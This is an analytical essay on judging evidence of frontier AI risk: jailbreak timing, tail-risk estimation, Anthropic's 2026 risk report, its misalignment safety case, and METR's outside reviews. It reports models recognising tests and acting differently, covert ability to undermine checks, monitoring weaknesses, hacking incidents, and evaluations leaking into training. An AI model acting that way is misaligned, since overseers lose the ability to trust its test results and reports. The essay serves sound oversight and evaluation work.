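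This argument assumes that models always behave well when they are aware of being tested. If awareness doesn't change their behaviour, the fivefold improvement is real. If it makes them more reckless, because nobody can get hurt in a test, the improvement may be even larger.

Measuring awareness accurately matters just as much. Suppose the older model's 20% is correct, but the newer model is aware in 84% of runs and mentions it in only 60%. All 20 cases of misbehaviour then come from 160 unaware runs, a misbehaviour rate of 12.5%, so there has been no improvement.

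To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers could add or remove signs of testing in a random half of the runs and keep everything else the same. Comparing runs in which the model was aware with runs in which it wasn't can't settle the question, because crude scenarios may be both easier to recognise as tests and less likely to prompt misbehaviour.

Researchers could also alter the model's internal activity directly. Heidari and colleagues made some models mention testing more often this way. But strong alterations can damage a model, and one model sometimes returned empty answers. Researchers would therefore need to compare the effects with those of equally large random alterations, to check that they hadn't simply made the model worse at everything.

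### What a longer time to defeat a safeguard shows

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

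This roughly fortyfold increase is good evidence that some safeguards became much stronger, but it doesn't mean the risk became forty times smaller. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and a 10-minute barrier would stop 100 of them while a seven-hour barrier would stop 800. With the stronger barrier, the number who get through falls by 78%, from 900 to 200. Those 200 are also the most persistent, and probably the most likely to complete the other steps of an attack.

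Attackers can share a jailbreak, so the time a developer takes to fix one matters too. If attackers start looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer blocks the last one, the share of time in which they have one that works is

$$\frac{\text{time to fix}}{\text{time to find} + \text{time to fix}}$$

| Time to find | Time to fix | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 48 hours | 87% |
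| 70 hours | 48 hours | 41% |
| 7 hours | 2 hours | 22% |

In this example, fixing jailbreaks within two hours helps more than making them take ten times as long to find. A test that measures only how long a jailbreak takes to find is not enough to calculate the risk, which also depends on how long the jailbreak takes to fix.

The hours needed to defeat a safeguard also depend on who is attacking and with what tools. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are a poor measure of protection if software can do the work, so testers should also report the cost of an automated attack. They should retest old safeguards with new tools too, because a safeguard that took seven hours to defeat last year may take less now.

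A test of an open-weight model as released doesn't show how safe altered copies are, so the results need a further check. In October 2026 UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training.

### Failures too rare to find

Testers may never see a failure that happens once in a billion uses, and a long run of clean tests can't rule it out. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such a failure without finding an example of one. The quantity to estimate is

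$$P_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

Here *x* is an input drawn from *D*, the range of inputs the model might receive, and *M*(*x*) is the model's response. *C* is a detector that gives 1 if the response would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise.

Researchers could study the model's internal workings instead of waiting for a bad response. Suppose a catastrophic response would require 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active on a given input is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is small enough to ignore.

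As with safeguards that fail together, independence matters enormously. If one feature is active for one input in 100, and each further feature has a 50% chance of joining those already active, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{19} \approx 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is about one in 50 million, which a widely used model could reach quickly.

One proposed method describes the spread of activity in a model's first layer with a simple mathematical distribution, then calculates how each later layer changes that distribution. The final distribution gives the probability of catastrophe. In principle, this could expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would have a small probability of mistaking a test for real use, and the method might detect that probability even if testers never saw the mistake happen.

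The method was far from practical when the researchers described it. In their experiments it hadn't beaten importance sampling, an older technique in which testers try suspicious inputs more often and then correct for that. They also didn't know how to build a suitable detector, which has to catch a reasonable share of catastrophic responses while still making it possible to build a useful model that almost never sets it off.

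In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how likely each of many test questions was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest probabilities to predict the worst results from a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The method could reveal problems that a small trial would miss. But a model may answer billions of questions, and the forecast assumes that later questions resemble the tested ones.

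### Results that would be strong evidence

Much stronger evidence than today's is possible without new mathematics. The table gives the results that should persuade a sceptical reader of three common claims.

| Claim | Strong evidence |
|---|---|
| **The model lacks a dangerous ability** | Outside experts with a large budget, using a version without safeguards that they have trained to do its best, can't get it to complete tasks that skilled people can |
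| **The model behaves better** | Misbehaviour falls on tests the developer hasn't seen, stays low when testers remove signs of a test, and also falls in records of ordinary use |
| **The safeguards are stronger** | Several independent teams with the best automated tools need far more time and money to get past them, and the developer fixes what they find within hours |

Successful forecasts would be stronger evidence still. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish how many unauthorised actions it expects per million hours of use, and an outside body could later count how many occurred. If the forecasts were close for several models in a row, including some that did worse than their predecessors, there would be good reason to trust the next improvement in test results. The forecasts would cover only failures common enough to count, so applying them to catastrophes would still mean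 assuming that the rarest failures become less likely when the common ones do.

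## Developers' risk reports and the outsiders who review them

Much of the evidence about a model's risk stays inside the company that built it. Some developers now publish a risk report, their own assessment of the catastrophic risk from their models, and let outsiders review it. A reader has to judge both the developer's argument and whether the reviewers could have found its mistakes.

### How to read a safety case

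A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for decades. Here is a simplified one for a hypothetical model that can answer detailed questions about biology.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Selling access to this model adds very little to the yearly risk of a biological attack |
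| **Supporting claims** | Filters block dangerous requests, and staff notice and ban people who keep trying |
| **Evidence** | Results from outside testers who tried to get past the filters, and records of how quickly staff responded |
| **Defeaters** | A jailbreak that works for weeks, or a group of users whose requests never pass through the filters |

A defeater is a finding that would make a claim fail. A developer has little reason to look hard for defeaters, so readers should try to think of some themselves.

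The conclusion applies only to the stated use. The example covers customers, so it provides no reassurance about employees who use the model without filters. The strength of the conclusion also depends on how the supporting claims fit together. If it requires three independent claims to be true, and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all three are true is only 73% (0.9³). If any one of them would be enough, the conclusion is far more secure, just as several independent safeguards are safer than one.

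### The argument in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release Model 2.

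The part on misalignment is close to a full safety case. It considers a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight routes by which this could happen, including sabotage of safety research and interference with decisions in governments. It then divides the risk into five parts:

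$$R = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}} + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

- "Known" is misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen.
- "Pervasive" is severe misalignment that nobody has discovered and that affects the model in most situations.
- "Context" is undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations.
- "Other" is harm by a route that isn't among the eight.
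- "Engineered" is misalignment that somebody put there on purpose.

Each of the first three parts is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the chance that safeguards fail. Anthropic supports its low estimates with numbered claims.

| Part of the risk | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
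|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| **Pervasive** | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| **Context** | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |
| **Other** | Low overall (Claim 7) | | |
| **Engineered** | Low overall (Claim 8) | | |

Claim 1 isn't in the table because it supports most of the others. The claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Anthropic often argues that a problem is unlikely because nobody has seen it, but this argument is weak if the model can hide what it is doing. For example, Anthropic says that it found no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models, and that it expects to notice if a model repeatedly attempts something harmful.

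How much a clean result should reassure reviewers depends on how likely the checks were to find a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden fault, and that checks would find such a fault 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault drops to 1.1%. But if the model could hide well enough that the checks would find only 20% of such faults, a clean result would lower the chance only to 8.2%.

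The same weakness would also affect the safeguards. If the safeguards stop a fault from doing harm as often as the checks would find it, the chance of a fault that also gets past the safeguards is 0.11% in the first case and 6.5% in the second. One mistaken claim makes the risk about 60 times as high because it changes two of the probabilities that are multiplied to calculate the risk.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument, which amount to defeaters:

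- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.
- Misalignment that appears only in some situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The incidents of summer 2026 fit the last of these fairly well, since the pre-release audits had given no warning of them.

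Some of the other claims have thin support. Anthropic defends Claim 7 largely by saying that its staff thought carefully about possible routes and these were the ones they found. For Claim 8, it argues that tampering with a model would be difficult and that few people would want a catastrophe. Part of Claim 3 relies on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found the misalignment easy to spot. These experiments are weak evidence about misalignment that arises by accident, which may be subtler. Anthropic says the Hugging Face attack made it less confident in this argument.

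Some evidence was also missing when Anthropic published. It hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the British test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It also hadn't run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, although the rating covers that model.

### Four ratings for misalignment

Anthropic summarises each risk in words. Its ratings for misalignment have moved slowly.

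| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | Models released by summer 2025 | Very low, "but not fully negligible" |
| **February 2026** | "Sabotage" | Very low |
| **April 2026** | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, "but higher than for previous models" |
| **August 2026** | "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Low |

The first entry comes from a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In April Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low", so the ratings alone showed no change until August.

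The August change had a different cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as attributing it to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. This was reasonable, because a company that has just been surprised by its own models should trust its arguments less, even if it can't find a flaw in them.

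The two ratings therefore can't show how much the risk rose between February and August. The models had become more capable, but Anthropic had also learned about behaviour it had previously missed, some of which dated from before the February report. It had also renamed the threat model, previously called "Sabotage", and rearranged the supporting claims. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to reassess February's models using the August method and evidence.

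### The filters that were off for eleven months

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic did correct the old rating. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers, filters meant to block help with such weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers didn't cover the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

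Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. According to The Next Web, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clear misuse.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. If 34 of the 378 test transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size. It would also have been useful, because Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have got a job as a tester before April 2026. The result also depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

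Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". That changes the comparison over time:

| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings as published** | Very low | Low |
| **Ratings after the correction** | Low | Low |
| **Filters on contractors' traffic** | Off | On |

The risk appears to have risen according to the published ratings and stayed the same according to the corrected ones. But the risk from this gap fell in April, when Anthropic closed it. The estimate rose because the company had discovered an existing danger.

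The February report didn't cover the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk, so readers could have checked every argument in it and still missed the problem. Anthropic says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It was right to include this in its assessment, because a company's past oversights are evidence that it may be overlooking other things now, and few risk models account for them.

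### Two rewritten thresholds

Anthropic also changed the thresholds that are meant to trigger stronger precautions. Three new versions of its scaling policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, the last one a week before the date that the August report covers.

The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, but now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The models may therefore have met the old one.

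The old phrase "significantly help" is vague and might cover a good textbook, which is a fair argument for the change. But the change also made it easier for a model to be "below the threshold" in August than in February. Anthropic could have kept its reports comparable by stating whether its July models met the old wording as well as the new one.

The second rewritten threshold, for automated AI research, is now a doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. The public August report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private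 report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

For practical purposes, 1.97 and 2 are the same number, since the uncertainty is far larger than the gap between them. A threshold still requires a yes or a no, and the public version gave only the "no". Anthropic could have published "about two, and we can't tell which side" without revealing anything about how it trains models.

### What a word can hide

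Anthropic attaches no numbers to the ratings "very low" and "low". If "very low" meant a yearly risk below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, a ninefold rise from 0.01% to 0.09% would leave the rating unchanged, but a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would change it.

Verbal risk ratings can't be added up. Four threat models rated "low" could mean a total risk of about 0.4% a year or nearly 4%, depending on whether "low" means 0.1% or 1%, and a government might choose different policies for those two totals. Verbal ratings also don't show whether one developer's "low" is safer than another's "moderate".

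Even readers who know the subject can lose track of the risk ratings. METR's review of the February report gives the rating for automated research as "very low". A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), implies that it was "low", because it describes the rating as staying at "low" in August, though with less conviction because models had outgrown the best tests. METR's account of the February rating is more reliable because METR examined that section closely.

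A wide range, such as "between 0.01% and 1% a year", would solve most of the problem usually given as the reason for describing risk in words, which is that numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows. Giving a range would also force the company to decide what it believes, and later readers could see whether the whole range had moved or only one end.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports

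METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's risk ratings while doubting the arguments for them. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

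METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of the research itself. By November, that objection looked like the most important point in the review.

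In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

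When an outside reviewer agrees with a developer's risk rating, the reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Good safeguards may still work on the next model, but risk that is low because models lack dangerous abilities will rise as models improve. Anthropic and METR gave the same rating in August 2026, but METR's reasoning is much less reassuring about 2027.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is the most serious criticism in the review. Suppose an assessment gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who started with a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower it only to about 16% after seeing a "low" result. If "low" were equally likely in both cases, the result should not change the reader's estimate.

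The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

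The risk can still be low when a threshold is crossed, because the threshold is meant to give early warning. But it is useful only if crossing it leads to stronger precautions. If a company and its reviewer can look at the same data and disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, the company can delay those precautions without openly breaking its policy.

### One assessment of four developers

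A review of Anthropic's report can't show whether other companies are doing better or worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt at a comparison. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that built them. METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so, and it could test internal models and read their reasoning.

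80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that, as part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says the researcher found weaknesses but concluded that exploiting them would be very hard for current models. Like the October verdict, this conclusion depends on the models' limits, so it needs rechecking with each new generation.

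METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in its monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR hasn't verified the fixes.

Assessing a whole company covers more than assessing one model before its release, including models that the public never sees and safeguards that several models share. It also lets reviewers ask four companies the same question in the same month, which separately written risk reports don't allow.

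### Safety cases before a decision

The August report described models that Anthropic was already using. OpenAI is trying to make the safety argument before it decides whether to use a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it announced that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

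A safety case is more useful before the model moves on, because a reviewer who finds a flaw can still stop it. A review published three months afterwards can only influence the next model. But early review also puts pressure on the reviewers, because each week they spend delays a product. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the model moves on. Outsiders will learn most from the cases that fail, so OpenAI should publish how many models its reviewers have sent back and why.

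### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's access determines which mistakes they can find. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They could test the reasoning and compare the private evidence with the public version, but couldn't look for anything the company had failed to write down.

**Time and staff** are a bigger obstacle to outside review than they may seem. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. It included about fifteen interviews and covered one question at one company. Reviewing four threat models at six companies twice a year, with the same effort for each review, would take about 29 full-time reviewers. There are probably not many more people than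 that outside the developers who could do it well.

**Freedom to publish** has varied a great deal, even for the same reviewer.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What a company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Risk Report** | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Non-public evidence that it hadn't approved |
| **Misalignment review, October** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
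| **Assessment of research speed, November** | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| **Embedded team, since October** | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team can see | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

The terms in the first row come from *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's posts. It also says that the companies had no editorial control.

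A company that can veto a review may influence it without using the veto, because reviewers may soften harsh sentences that could get the whole review blocked. METR reports that Anthropic's comments on the October review led only to small changes and didn't alter its conclusions. The review's harsh judgements make this easy to believe. But readers can't see any reviews that a company has blocked, so a right of veto makes every published review less convincing.

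**Independent pay** should mean more than refusing a fee. METR took no money from Anthropic for the research assessment, but it received free tokens (the computing time needed to run Claude), which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says that several developers have given it access and tokens. A grant could easily replace the free tokens, but access would be harder to replace.

The prospect of a job can be a stronger incentive than tokens. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR was right to disclose this, but a rule barring reviewers from joining a company for a year after assessing it would be better. The rule would make reviewing less attractive to some of the few people who can do it, so funders would have to pay them well.

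### The evidence behind the acceleration estimate

For the November assessment, METR had excellent access but limited freedom to publish. It concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which gave an estimate of 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

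METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the pace of progress has doubled, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. This estimate is very important to anyone worried about automated research, but the public can't check it properly. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down.

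Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals and could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But Anthropic would also lose its commercial advantage by publishing such an account, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage decided a particular redaction.

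Halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check could have replaced guesses about what share of its computing power a leading developer uses for safety with a measured figure. A single percentage seems unlikely to have helped a competitor train a better model.

METR handled the redactions well. It had negotiated the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Without that table, readers would have taken the benchmark index for the whole case, when METR had seen much more. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

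Anthropic could protect its secrets and still have someone check the evidence. It could give the full version to a government institute with cleared staff, or publish the redacted parts after a year, when rivals would gain little from them. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would be slower and more hostile, but it wouldn't require Anthropic's agreement.

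### Is METR a real check?

METR's role as an outside reviewer is open to several objections. It reviews companies at their invitation, on terms they can change, and it can't delay a release or impose a fine. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time. Its staff and the developers' staff know each other and sometimes move between the organizations. A company can therefore get credit for an outside review while risking little more than some embarrassing criticism.

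Yet METR's reviews have been tougher than this suggests. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, questioned its methods in October and disputed its reading of a threshold in November, which a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. METR's involvement has also led to new findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the fourth of its hacking incidents only because it was gathering transcripts for METR.

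METR is a good source of information about the risk and can tell the public that a company's argument is weak, but it can't act on that finding as a court or an aviation regulator could. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web pointed out in August that the Trust hadn't done so.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions the whole idea of checking companies' claims about losing control of AI, arguing that they are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra argues that outsiders should therefore concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and the public could see which evaluators are good.

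Cotra is right about the current claims. Anthropic's safety case repeatedly uses "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and no observation would clearly contradict either. But verification and research needn't compete. A reviewer can check whether the filters are on for all traffic while the science of misalignment is still unsettled, and the eleven-month gap shows that such checks are needed.

### A second opinion from Claude

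Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude took 24 minutes. It noted its own conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but it made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
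- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, although it could have published a general description.

Anthropic accepted that the criticisms were fair and published them, but said it didn't have time to address the first two in more detail.

The second criticism weakens the main argument. Claim 3 depends partly on Anthropic's alignment tests, and a model that has seen similar tests in training may do well on them without being well aligned.

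A model can read far more internal material in half an hour than a human reviewer could in a week, so reviews like this are worth having. Their praise deserves little weight, since a misaligned model would have a strong incentive to give it. Specific criticisms are more useful because people can check them. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating, which readers could not have learned from the rating alone.

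### Reviewers who work inside

Embedded reviewers could combine this kind of access with independence from the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff almost the same internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

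The contractors' platforms provide the best argument for embedding reviewers in the company. Nobody who reviewed the February report could have learned from it that 133 million exchanges had bypassed the filters, because its writers didn't know. A reviewer inside the company could have asked for a list of every route by which people reach a model, then tested whether the filters worked on each one. Embedded reviewers can also examine how a decision was made and check a month later whether the company fixed what it promised to fix.

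Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Unlike readers of the published report, an embedded reviewer can test that assumption directly.

Reviewers who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their view of what is normal. They will also see more secrets, so they may have to leave more out of what they publish. Reviewers can have the right to publish a conclusion without the right to publish the evidence for it, as the November redactions showed.

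Rotating the staff about every six months would help with the first problem. The contract could address the second by letting the reviewers pass anything they consider urgent to a government body without the company's permission. Anthropic should also commit to the arrangement for several years, because reviewers who could lose access next month will always have a reason to soften their criticism.
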